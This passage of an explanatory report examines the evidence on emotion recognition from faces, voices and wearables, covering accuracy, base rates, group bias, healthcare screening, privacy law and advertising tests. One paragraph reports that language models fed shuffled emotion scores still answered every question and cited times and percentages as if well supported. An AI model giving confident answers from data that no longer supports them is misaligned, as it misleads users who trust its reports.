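Averaging helps because personal habits cancel out. One viewer frowns while concentrating and another hardly ever smiles, but the average of a large group is much steadier. If *s* is the share of the relevant variation in expression that one viewer's reaction captures, then the average of *N* viewers captures

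*Ns* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*s*)

Cowen and colleagues found that *s* was 14.5% in the United States. By this formula, ten American viewers capture about 63% and fifty about 89%. In Japan, *s* was only 3.1%, which gives about 24% for ten viewers and 62% for fifty.

The single-face correlations may be too low to show how much a face reveals about its owner, because the researchers compared each face with other people's reports. On the other hand, they told participants to "use your face expressively", which people at home do not normally do, so the correlations may be too high for everyday expressions. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion recognition, so they had no obvious motive to play down what a single face shows.

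More emotion categories have therefore not rescued the individual reading. They have strengthened the case for group averages, which puts an advertiser who wants the average reaction of several hundred viewers on firmer ground than a clinic that acts on one patient's face. (Whether the average reaction predicts sales is a separate matter.)

### From the laboratory to daily life

Systems usually perform worse outside the conditions they were trained in, even when they only measure facial movements and don't infer emotions. Barrett and colleagues report that software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed photographs. In a 2017 contest with more ordinary pictures, accuracy fell below 83%, though newer programs probably do better.

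*Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, August 2026) offers a good test of emotion inference from pulse readings. It used pulse recordings (PPG) from people who wore smartwatches in everyday life for four weeks. An app asked them from time to time whether they had felt an intense emotion a certain number of minutes earlier. The 24 people in the test group gave 3,066 usable answers, of which 1,475 were "yes". The software only had to predict yes or no from ten seconds of pulse, without naming the emotion.

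The researchers first let a neural network learn general patterns from more than two million unlabelled stretches of pulse, recorded from 22 other people. They then checked that it had learned something useful. It could distinguish running or walking on a treadmill from sitting with an F1 score of 0.90, against 0.50 for guessing. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. (Here it is an average over both answers, so that a model cannot score well by always saying "yes".)

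The network scored 0.45 or 0.46 when detecting emotions in people it had not seen before, no better than random guessing, which scored 0.46. Versions without the preliminary training scored 0.46 to 0.48. The network had learned a good deal about pulses, but this did not help it detect emotions in new people.

Kunc and colleagues then trained a separate model for each person on that person's data from earlier days and tested it on later days. The score rose to 0.54, against 0.49 for guessing on the same days. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). The gain disappeared when they added other people's data to the training set.

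This test was hard because the app often asked its question after an earlier model had detected signs of an intense emotion, so many of the "no" answers probably come from moments when the pulse looked emotional. Ten seconds may also be too short, and a watch that also measured movement and skin conductance might do better. But personal calibration reduces privacy. Half of each person's days went into building and tuning the personal model, and throughout those days the wearer had to keep reporting their emotions to the system.

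Speech classifiers also lose accuracy when the recordings differ from those they were trained on. *EmotionAI* (Mak, Ihianle and Machado, June 2026) describes a tool that analyses interviews on the user's own computer. Its speech classifier was trained on IEMOCAP, a database of emotional speech in English. It was then tested on 672 clips from RAVDESS, another English database. In the clips, 24 actors speak in a happy, angry, sad or neutral way. The classifier got 48.8% right, compared with 28.6% for always choosing the same common label.

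That average combines very different results for different emotions. The classifier recognised 87.5% of the angry clips but only one of the 192 sad ones, and its F1 score for sadness was 0.010. It labelled most of the sad clips happy or angry. Mak and colleagues explain that the RAVDESS actors perform sadness with more energy than the speakers in the classifier's training data. A much simpler model trained on RAVDESS scored 0.677 for sadness, so the recordings do contain usable cues. The classifier had learned how one set of speakers sounds when sad, and this did not carry over to another set speaking the same language.

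Users may not notice such errors. The tool passes its emotion scores to language models, which answer questions about the interview. Mak and colleagues shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the right moments in the interview. The language models still answered every question and cited times and percentages about as often as before, so answers based on wrong readings looked just as well supported as those based on the original ones.

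General-purpose models do much better at the related task of rating how intense an emotion is. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.831 between models' intensity ratings of RAVDESS videos and the average ratings of human coders, after correcting for noise in the human ratings. This is higher than the estimated reliability of the coders' own arousal ratings. Newer models may do better. However, the coders were judging performances, so the result shows only that a model can stand in for a human observer of an actor. Rating the strength of an emotion is also a different task from naming it.

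### Why testing on familiar people inflates scores

Many published scores look better than those of Kunc and colleagues because researchers split recordings at random into training and test sets, so the same people appear in both.

This inflates scores in two ways. First, the test set may contain near-copies of the training examples, as it may have in the Wi-Fi heart-rate study. Second, a model can exploit differences in how often people report emotions. Suppose Anna answers "yes" 90% of the time and Ben 10%. A model that can identify them by their pulse can always predict "yes" for Anna and "no" for Ben, and be right 90% of the time without detecting any emotion. This shortcut is realistic, since the share of "yes" answers varied widely between people in the smartwatch study.

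Researchers can estimate how well a product will work for a new customer on the first day by training the model on everyone except one person, testing it on that person, and repeating this for each participant. Mak and colleagues do not report separating the actors in this way when they tested the simpler model. Each actor supplied 28 clips, so most actors would normally have had clips in both the training and test sets. The model's overall accuracy of 71.0% is therefore probably higher than it would be for a new speaker.

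Training a system on a person's own data is legitimate if the finished product will also train on each user's data. The test should then use data recorded on later days than the training data, as Kunc and colleagues did, and the seller should not present the result as the accuracy for new users.

### Differences between groups

An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. Some of these differences come from the sensors. Google's phone-camera system gave pulse readings much less often for people with dark skin than for those with light skin. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because their smartwatch signals were too poor.

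Software that infers emotion from faces can give different results by race and age. Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) compared two commercial programs on photographs of professional basketball players. One rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. The other rated Black players as more contemptuous than white players when their expressions were ambiguous. Eugenia Kim and colleagues, in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), tested four commercial systems and found that all of them did best on young adults and worst on older adults, with little or no difference between men and women. These findings are a reason to test current systems, but they don't describe those systems, because vendors have changed their products since.

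Culture affects how strongly people show an emotion. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American faces and applied it to Japanese ones, or the reverse, its predictions got worse. The predictions improved greatly once the researchers adjusted for the typical intensity of expression in each country. Expressions of joy and disgust, among others, were much weaker in Japan, so a system calibrated on Americans could mistake a delighted Japanese viewer for a mildly pleased one. The Japanese survey had only 61 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The adjustment is simple for a national panel, but for an individual the system would need to know or guess the person's cultural background, which is also sensitive information.

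There is less evidence on disability. Babak Taati and colleagues reported in 2019 that programs that locate points on the face were less accurate for older adults with dementia than for those without it. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, so software that relies on smiles would probably underestimate how happy some patients are. Clinics might most want to monitor people with cardiovascular disease or mental health disorders, but Kunc and colleagues did not include such patients and warn that they should not use systems trained on healthy populations.

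### When the state is rare

A system can have good error rates and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are in the state a system is meant to detect, such as severe distress. With a sensitivity of 80%, the system flags 80% of the people in that state, or 40 people. With a specificity of 90%, it wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, or 95 people. As a result, 95 of its 135 alarms are false.

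| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, or about 30%. False alarms outnumber correct flags because 10% of 950 people is more than 80% of 50. The system is right about 895 of the 1,000 people, so a vendor could advertise it as 89.5% accurate, even though a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 950.

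The share of correct flags depends on how common the state is. If 500 of the 1,000 people were in it, the same system would flag 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 89% of its flags would be right. Researchers often test on data in which about half the examples show the target state, so a product can perform as well as its developers promised and still produce mostly false alarms in use, when the state is rare.

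Lower sensitivity reduces the share of flags that are correct. If a system with the same specificity relied on people making the expected face, and they did so in 22% of cases, it would flag 11 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 10% of its flags would be right.

Repeated readings improve accuracy only if their errors are independent. Someone whose mouth naturally turns down at the corners may get the same false label every day, and a manager who looks at a month of readings could mistake that consistency for confirmation.

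### Who decides what a feeling means

If the system improved until almost every flag was right, most of the 95 people with false flags would no longer be wrongly described as distressed. The 50 people in distress might also benefit if the flag brought help. But some of them may have good reasons for hiding their distress, and a more accurate system would expose them more reliably.

Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that the person who has a feeling should have the final say on its label, however good the software becomes. R. S. Kim had already proposed this principle, called "affective sovereignty", as an ethical commitment. Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement.

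If many people label the same clip under the same instructions, 40% might choose "confused", 40% "disappointed" and 20% "neutral". Asking more people gives a better estimate of these shares but does not make everyone agree. Most datasets use only a few observers, which tends to make the disagreement look smaller than it is. If a population is evenly split between two labels, two people picked at random would disagree 50% of the time, but a researcher who estimated this rate from the shares among only three observers would get 33% on average.

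A system trained on such labels can output "confused" with high confidence, but that confidence shows at most how well it predicts a label, and the ambiguity remains. Inoshita adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a device's output as final on something the device cannot determine. For example, a scale marked in grams cannot settle a difference of less than a gram. Since the person knows most about their own history, goals and situation, they should have the final authority.

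Inoshita's weakest step is to draw conclusions about a person's feelings from disagreement among observers. Disagreement among strangers who watch a clip doesn't show that the person in it has an ambiguous feeling, or that a system with other data could not infer it. The limit is also less absolute than Inoshita suggests, because a researcher with enough observers could measure the disagreement quite precisely. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people know their own context best.

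That claim is plausible, though people can be wrong about themselves. Barrett and colleagues mention people who cannot put their emotions into words, and a therapist may have good reason to doubt a patient who claims to be fine. Inoshita answers that the authority is procedural. It gives people the right to interpret their own feelings and take responsibility for the interpretation, without assuming that they are infallible. This seems a sensible default even if the derivation fails, because emotion readings of individuals are so weak. Someone wearing a smartwatch, for example, usually knows whether a racing pulse at noon came from an argument or from the stairs.

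Inoshita accepts that emotion recognition can be valid for groups, but points out that many products, such as a car that changes the cabin sound when the driver seems frustrated, act on individuals. Organisations using these products should therefore tell people which emotion the system attributed to them and with what confidence, and let them correct or reject it. This would help people the system has misread, but would do little for someone whose hidden grief it has correctly detected, because there is no error to correct and other people may already have seen the label.

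## Use in healthcare

Some patients cannot or choose not to say what they feel. This gives healthcare a stronger reason than advertising to infer individuals' feelings, but it also means that a wrong inference can leave a patient in pain or put a false depression score in their medical record.

### Pain in people who cannot speak

A person with advanced dementia who cannot say that a hip hurts may shout or hit out when staff move them. Staff can easily mistake this for a symptom of the dementia. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) cites research that found pain in up to 57% of people with dementia admitted to hospital unexpectedly. NHS England says that care homes under-use paper scales for observing pain because the scales take a lot of work and rely on the assessor's judgement.

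PainChek is an Australian phone app that carers use to assess pain. A carer films the person's face for three seconds, and software looks for nine muscle movements linked to pain, such as tightened eyelids and a wrinkled nose. The carer then completes a checklist of 33 other signs, including crying, restlessness and resisting care. Each facial movement or other sign adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 to 42 severe pain. Staff use the result to decide whether to look for a cause or give a painkiller.

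PainChek's face software supplies at most 9 of the 42 points in the pain score. If it detected all nine signs and the carer ticked nothing, the result would be "mild". This limits the harm from a bad camera reading, but most of the score depends on the carer's judgement. Several items on the carer's checklist, such as crying and aggression, can also be signs of fear or grief. In *Pain in people with dementia*, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 care-home residents. The odds of a moderate or severe pain score were 12 times as high when the carer had ticked "distressed". Hoti and colleagues acknowledge that the score's design may inflate such links, since ticking "distressed" adds a point.

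In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised PainChek Adult through its De Novo process for devices with no equivalent on the market. The FDA order limits the app to trained health workers assessing non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia, and they must interpret the score alongside all other clinical information. According to the order, a score that is too high can lead to inappropriate treatment, and one that is too low can leave pain untreated. Australia's regulator, the TGA, allows broader advertising. Its *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd* (2025) also covers people with other communication disorders and settings outside care homes.

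Sampson and colleagues tested the PainChek app on 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. They compared it mainly with PAINAD, a two-minute scale that an observer fills in. They report no sensitivity or specificity for PainChek, and these would be hard to establish because most of the patients could not confirm whether they were in pain. PAINAD indicated pain in 25 of the 63 patients at rest (40%), and PainChek indicated it in 17 of 120 assessments at rest (14%). After the patients moved, the figures were 51% for PAINAD and 33% for PainChek.

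Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable. Its scores rise and fall with PAINAD's, with a correlation of 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. The evidence for its pain categories looks weaker. Two people using the app at the same time chose the same category for 78% of resting patients, but most patients came out as "none", so much of this agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though another statistic, designed for such lopsided data, gave 0.76. Where PAINAD finds pain and PainChek does not, PainChek may be missing pain, or PAINAD, which needs only 2 points out of 10, may be picking up other kinds of distress. A hospital that bought the app to find overlooked pain would need to know which explanation is right.

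*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared the app with the Abbey Pain Scale, another observer-rated scale, in 103 US nursing-home residents. Agreement was 93% for no pain, 69% for mild, 75% for moderate and 83% for severe pain. However, the predictive value for severe pain was only 38%, probably because few residents had severe pain. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek.

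The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN210022)* describes a finger probe that helps anaesthetists decide on painkillers for patients who cannot speak. It converts pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement into a pain index from 0 to 100. A research wristband may contain the same sensors, but the readings are easier to interpret in an operating theatre. Staff can compare the index with an obvious cause, such as a surgical cut, and physical activity and emotion are less likely to affect the readings while the patient is anaesthetised.

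### Depression from the voice

Voice screening software takes anything from 20 seconds of speech to a whole phone call and estimates how the speaker would score on a depression questionnaire. A doctor, counsellor or insurer's case manager then decides whether to follow up. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary assessment, while a missed case may reassure someone who needs help.

The case for emotion recognition in healthcare is that many people with depression never get a diagnosis. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about half of cases in high-income countries go undetected. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 4% of US primary care patients are screened for depression. Software running in the background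 of an ordinary appointment could screen many of the others.

Mazur and colleagues evaluated a voice tool from Kintsugi, a Californian start-up and the lead researcher's employer. They used speech from more than 14,000 adults in the United States and Canada, recruited through social media, and compared the tool's results with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form on which people rate their own symptoms of depression. They reported a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%, and the tool flagged 20% of cases as too uncertain to decide without a clinician.

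Karlin and colleagues used real phone calls between members of a US health insurer and its case managers. Software from Ellipsis Health analysed both the words and the sound of the voice. The researchers first removed the part of each call in which the case manager read out the questionnaire. They refined the model on 1,336 calls and tested it on 671 calls from other people, whose scores they withheld until the model had made its predictions. The reference standard was the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. At the usual cut-off of 10 points, sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. The average error was 4.1 points on a 24-point scale, and the model tended to underestimate the most severe cases.

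Karlin and colleagues report the same sensitivity and specificity for all subgroups by age, sex and social vulnerability, including one of only 51 people. Real subgroups would almost certainly differ a little, so these may be the overall figures repeated. A separate measure of agreement varied from 0.61 for the least vulnerable members to 0.44 for the most vulnerable. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity.

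More than half of the people in this test (379 of 671) scored 10 or above, so about 77% of the software's flags would be correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients were depressed, out of every 1,000 patients the same software would flag 72 of the 100 who were depressed and 252 of the 900 who were not, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

The PHQ-9 questionnaire does better than the voice tools. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) cites a sensitivity and specificity of 85% for the PHQ-9 against a diagnostic interview, which would make 39% of its flags correct in that clinic. The real gap is probably larger, because the voice tools were compared with the questionnaire and would inherit some of its errors. Staff should probably use the questionnaire when they can, and voice screening makes most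 sense where nobody would ask its nine questions.

Wiley and colleagues also showed that a model's measured performance can depend heavily on the questionnaire chosen as the reference. They recorded pregnant women in the United States and ran Kintsugi's model on the recordings without retraining it. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person above the questionnaire's cut-off than to one below it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was about 0.71 on speech from general psychiatric interviews. In the pregnant women it was 0.51 against the PHQ-8, but 0.65 against a modified version of a scale designed for mothers.

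This is probably because the PHQ-8 covers tiredness, sleep and appetite, which pregnancy changes anyway, while the other scale is more about mood. The model's scores were associated with crying, sadness and feeling overwhelmed, but only the link with crying remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wiley and colleagues had not planned the comparison between questionnaires, so it needs repeating, but it is still a good reason to test a voice tool on the patients a clinic sees.

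### When the voice contradicts the patient

Supporters of voice screening argue that it can identify people who play down their symptoms. Karlin and colleagues found 42 calls in which the software and the questionnaire differed by at least two levels of severity. Therapists who listened to the calls without knowing either result agreed with the software twice as often as with the questionnaire. This is some evidence that the software can detect what people leave out, although the sample is tiny and the therapists were judging the same calls as the software.

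*Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* (2023) treats it as a flaw in questionnaires that patients may answer inaccurately, for example to protect their salary or career. Inaccurate answers do make depression harder to measure, but a patient may have deliberately decided not to tell an employer or insurer, and software that corrects the answer overrides that decision.

Karlin and colleagues studied calls to an insurer. Members had agreed to recording "for quality and training purposes", and the ethics board classed the study as a quality improvement project, exempt from its ongoing oversight. Callers who agree to recording on those terms would hardly expect to be scored for depression. They would expect it even less in calls about physical illness, where the researchers see particular promise because case managers do not routinely ask about depression.

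### What became of two screening companies

Kintsugi never reached the market as a cleared medical device. According to AI Directory, the company announced its commercial closure on 11 February 2026. Hart reports in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that it had failed to get FDA clearance in time and released most of its technology as open source. In *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, its founder, Grace Chang, described the release as a gift to the mental health community after $30 million of investment.

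Researchers have already benefited, because Wiley and colleagues were able to test the model independently. But other developers can now work with it without the clinicians and checks that Kintsugi had planned for it.

Clarigent Health made an app, Clairity, that transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to estimate students' suicide risk. More than 80 schools in Cincinnati had used it before the company closed. The *Cincinnati Enquirer*'s *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* reports that the company left its office and took its website offline in early 2025, two months after the newspaper investigated it. A school that buys such a service should agree in advance who will keep or delete the recordings if the company closes.

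### Stress and mood from wearables

Usually only the wearer acts on the stress score from a wristband or smartwatch. A false alert may lead only to an unnecessary breathing exercise, but repeated false alerts can worry an anxious person. A low score can be worse if it leads someone to think they are coping when they are not.

The evidence for individual scores is weak. In the smartwatch test by Kunc and colleagues, emotion detection in new people was no better than guessing. Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues followed nearly 800 students who wore Garmin watches for three months and reported their feelings several times a day. Their 2025 study found almost no relationship between the watch's stress score and the stress students reported, though the watches did better on sleep. This suggests a more modest use, in which a patient and therapist look at several weeks of sleep and activity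 data together and the patient explains what happened.

The FDA has cleared Empatica's medical wristbands for tasks such as detecting possible epileptic seizures. Doctors can confirm a seizure with video and brain recordings. Clearance for that purpose is not evidence that the same wristband can detect anxiety, though it can give that impression.

### Aids for autistic people

With aids that read expressions, the user points the sensor at somebody else, which reverses the usual arrangement. In the best-known trial, Catalin Voss, Dennis Wall and colleagues at Stanford gave autistic children Google Glass, a head-worn display with a camera. When the child looked at a relative, software classified the relative's expression and showed or spoke a cue such as "happy", leaving the child to decide how to respond.

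A trial published in 2019 tested glasses that give the wearer cues about emotions. It involved 71 children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving behavioural therapy, 40 of whom also used the glasses at home for six weeks. Those 40 gained 4.6 points more than the others on a standard scale of social skills, but the differences on the other three main measures were not statistically significant. The social skills scale relies on parents' reports, and the parents knew whether their child had the glasses, so their hopes may have influenced the result. The trial did not measure how often the emotion cues were right, so it provides no figures for sensitivity or specificity.

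When glasses that label emotions for an autistic child are wrong, the child may comfort someone who is concentrating or miss that someone is upset. Regular use could also teach the child an overly simple rule, such as that a scowl means anger. Some autistic people object to the premise that only they need such help, since non-autistic people also misread autistic faces. The glasses seem fairly harmless as practice at home, where a parent can correct their mistakes. In a playground, they would film and label other children without their parents' consent.

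Google stopped selling Glass in 2023. General-purpose models can now offer similar help through an ordinary phone camera, usually without having been tested in a clinical trial.

### A score in the medical record

A pain score can influence care long after staff have forgotten how it was produced. A carer who sees "no pain" may stop looking for a cause, and staff on the next shift may see only the score. The carers in Hoti and colleagues' study had two hours' training on the app, which is enough to learn a checklist but may not be enough to learn when to distrust the app's results.

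Errors are also hard to remove. US patients can ask a clinic to amend their record, but the clinic can refuse if the record is accurate and complete. An entry such as "The software estimated a PHQ-8 score of 14" is accurate even if the patient was never depressed. Clinics could reduce the problem by storing the score as a prompt for a conversation and recording the clinician's own conclusion separately.

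If patients expect software to score their voices, some may say less or stop calling, and the clinician could then know less about them than before.

### Medical device or wellness app

Whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. Since 2016, US law has excluded from the definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's policy on low-risk wellness products lists stress management among the acceptable aims. A company can therefore sell an app that "helps you manage stress" without FDA review, but would normally need review for one that "detects anxiety disorder", even if both apps used the same sensor and calculation.

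The FDA requires PainChek to show that its app works on the intended patients, publish its test results and name groups for whom it may not work. A wellness app has none of these duties, so users may have no way to find out that its stress score has never been compared with anyone's actual stress.

Medical confidentiality also depends on who holds the data. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. It protects a depression score in a clinic's files, but usually not the same score in an app that someone downloaded on their own. Other laws may still apply, and European data protection law treats health data as sensitive whoever holds them.

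Protected health data can still be shared. HIPAA lets providers and insurers use records for treatment, payment and running their business, and it does not restrict data once identifying details have been properly removed. The 2.1 million assessments that Hoti and colleagues studied came from routine care, and PainChek supplied them in de-identified form under its agreements with care homes. The research could help residents, but few of those whose data was used could have understood the arrangement.

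Consumer products may be able to detect depression outside a clinic. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis*, a January 2026 study of Brazilian Portuguese speakers, classified people as depressed or not from their WhatsApp voice messages. Its sample lacked diversity, so it does not show that the method would work on everyone. But anyone who receives voice messages already has the kind of recordings the method uses, without being bound by a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

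### Mental-health data sent to advertisers

The best-documented leak to advertisers came from a therapy service and did not involve emotion recognition. In March 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing customers' data with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest after promising to keep it private. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million email addresses of customers and visitors to Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched more than 4 million of them to user accounts. BetterHelp also disclosed whether people had been in therapy before, which it had asked them in a sign-up questionnaire. It used the data to advertise to these people and to find others like them.

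BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising. The company had shared data through ordinary advertising tools, with no hacker involved. Even an email address was revealing because it came from a therapy service. An advertiser would learn considerably more from a daily mood score, including when a person was at their lowest.

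### The Illinois law on AI in therapy

In August 2025, Illinois restricted how therapists may use AI. Silverboard and Santana (2025), in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, attribute the law at least partly to news reports of therapy chatbots giving inaccurate and sometimes harmful advice. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, mostly concerns who may offer therapy, but it also bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states".

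AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, but the clause on emotions has no exception for professional review or client consent. A psychologist who ran voice-screening software during a session would therefore break the law even if the client had asked for it. Because the clause isn't limited to biometric data, it also appears to cover pasting a client's email into a chatbot and asking how the client feels, which would fall outside the EU's definition of emotion recognition.

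Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, including therapy notes. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's specific purpose and give consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. AI may also analyse anonymised data to track clients' progress, subject to a professional's review. The Act does not define "detect", and a note-taking program that writes "client seemed anxious" has arguably detected an emotion.

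The definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the emotion clause, as worded, does not bind psychiatrists who are medical doctors. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A mood app sold as self-help can therefore probably keep scoring its users' emotions, while a therapist is not allowed to, even though the therapist's strict duty of confidentiality gives clients more privacy.

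The ban goes too far for clients who want their emotions measured. Allowing the measurement with written consent and professional review would have matched the Act's approach to treatment plans. There are still reasons for a ban. A therapist can ask clients how they feel, and the accuracy figures above give little reason to prefer software. A flat ban is also easier to enforce than a rule that depends on how carefully someone reviewed a score.

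The state's professional regulator can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, as IDFPR (2025) explained when the law took effect. There appears to be no published fine so far.

Other states have since restricted AI therapy, though not necessarily by copying the emotion clause. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), Tennessee's law bans AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, and Vermont's bans AI from delivering mental health services independently.

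California's SB 903 bill would have banned anyone from using AI to detect emotions or mental states in psychotherapy, according to a May 2026 analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

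## Use in advertising and market research

Market researchers who test two versions of a commercial on recruited participants want to know how a typical audience reacts, so they can use group averages, which are much more accurate than readings of one face. Other uses depend on readings of individuals, such as when a screen in a shop or station selects what to display based on a passer-by's apparent emotions, or when a company infers a user's mood from their voice, posts or device to choose an advertisement for them. These people have often not consented to having their emotions analysed.

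### Testing advertisements on recruited viewers

Most tests use the webcam method described in the first section, with viewers at home or at work. Bishay, Page and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads*, point out that televisions, phones and talkative colleagues distort the results. The researchers work for Affectiva, and their software is designed to detect viewers who look away, talk, grow drowsy or leave the screen, so that the firm can exclude them before averaging the other viewers' responses.

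The advertiser can use the averages to re-edit an advertisement and, as McDuff and Berger (2019) suggest in *Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?*, to decide which of two advertisements should get the larger budget.

In the classic large study, *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (2015), McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues showed 170 advertisements to 1,223 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person watched ten and rated how much they liked each one. They also said how likely they were to buy the brands, about three days before watching and again afterwards. Affectiva's software scored every frame for smiles, raised eyebrows, disgust and valence.

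The software detected no expression in 83% of the frames where it found a face, and none at any point in 45% of the recordings. A single viewer's curve is therefore mostly flat. The researchers averaged the curves of about 72 viewers for each advertisement and used the result to predict whether the advertisement would be in the better-liked half.

Predictions based on faces alone had an AUC of 0.78 for liking and 0.76 for a rise in people's intention to buy, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the country and the type of product raised the AUC for liking to 0.84 but did not improve predictions of intention to buy.

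Liking an advertisement and intending to buy the product were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), so an advertiser who aims only for more smiles may make a commercial that people enjoy but that doesn't make them more likely to buy. Timing seemed to matter more, as the brand tended to appear just before the peak in smiling in the advertisements that raised intention to buy.

The sample was also unusual because everyone in it had agreed to be filmed. Only 48% of the people who started the survey had a working webcam, and only about half of those agreed to be recorded. The researchers balanced the sample by age, sex and income but could not adjust for people's willingness to be filmed.

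### From liking to sales

A much cheaper alternative to a webcam test is to ask viewers what they thought. *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* (Höfling and Alpers, 2023) compared the two methods. In a laboratory, 219 participants each watched eight of 64 commercials and rated their feelings, the advertisement and the brand. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that each model explained.

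| Outcome | Face only | Earlier ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking of the advertisement | 25% | 45% | 46% |
| Change in liking of the brand | 6% | 14% | 14–15% |
| Change in intention to buy | 3–6% | 26% | 26–28% |

Höfling and Alpers conclude that facial expressions add information beyond what people report. That is statistically true, but they add about one percentage point. Their contribution is probably even smaller than the first column suggests, because every model also included which commercial the person had watched. The comparison also slightly favors self-reports, since people who give high ratings on one question tend to do the same on the next. The better reason to film viewers is that the recording shows when they reacted, which a question at the end cannot.

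The evidence on recall is older. McDuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrodes measured viewers' facial muscle activity, and this was a more sensitive guide to recall than the viewers' own ratings. In another experiment they cite, people who had taken beta-blockers, which dampen emotional reactions, remembered fewer advertisements. These results suggest that emotion helps memory, but they come from laboratories and do not show that a webcam can predict recall.

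McDuff and Berger studied willingness to share advertisements by testing 230 of them on 2,106 paid panel members in five countries. People who smiled more said they were more willing to share the advertisement, but the researchers did not check whether anyone did. A viewer who smiled in an extra 30% of the frames rated their willingness about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. The link was less than half as strong in China as in the United States, although viewers in each country saw different advertisements.

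Advertisers most want to predict sales, and the main public evidence on this comes from a vendor. *Behavioral cues help predict impact of advertising on future sales* (Szirtes, Orozco and colleagues, 2017) used data from Mars, the maker of sweets and pet food. Five of the six researchers were at Realeyes, which sells this kind of test. The team recruited 18,793 people in six countries to watch 147 commercials and kept 12,262 sessions after quality checks. Mars supplied a sales rating for each commercial, based on how much more people bought if they had seen the campaign than if they had not.

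The model separated the stronger sellers from the weaker ones with an AUC of 0.75 and classified 74% of commercials correctly, against 53% for guessing. This is useful if it holds up, but performance was uneven. The AUC fell to 0.61 for confectionery when the model had trained only on other products, and to 0.53 for Russia when it had trained only on other countries. Earlier attempts with Mars data had produced mixed results, and when Szirtes and colleagues tried similar facial measures on their own commercials, they got an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58. They also seem to have chosen their measures, such as a change in expression in the last few seconds, by looking at the same 147 commercials, which would inflate the results.

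Stronger signs of disgust were associated with higher sales, and in McDuff and Berger's data, nose wrinkling was associated with slightly more willingness to share the ad. Perhaps viewers were enjoying a revolting joke. Whatever the reason, an advertiser who cut every scene labelled "disgust" could be removing scenes that made the ad effective.

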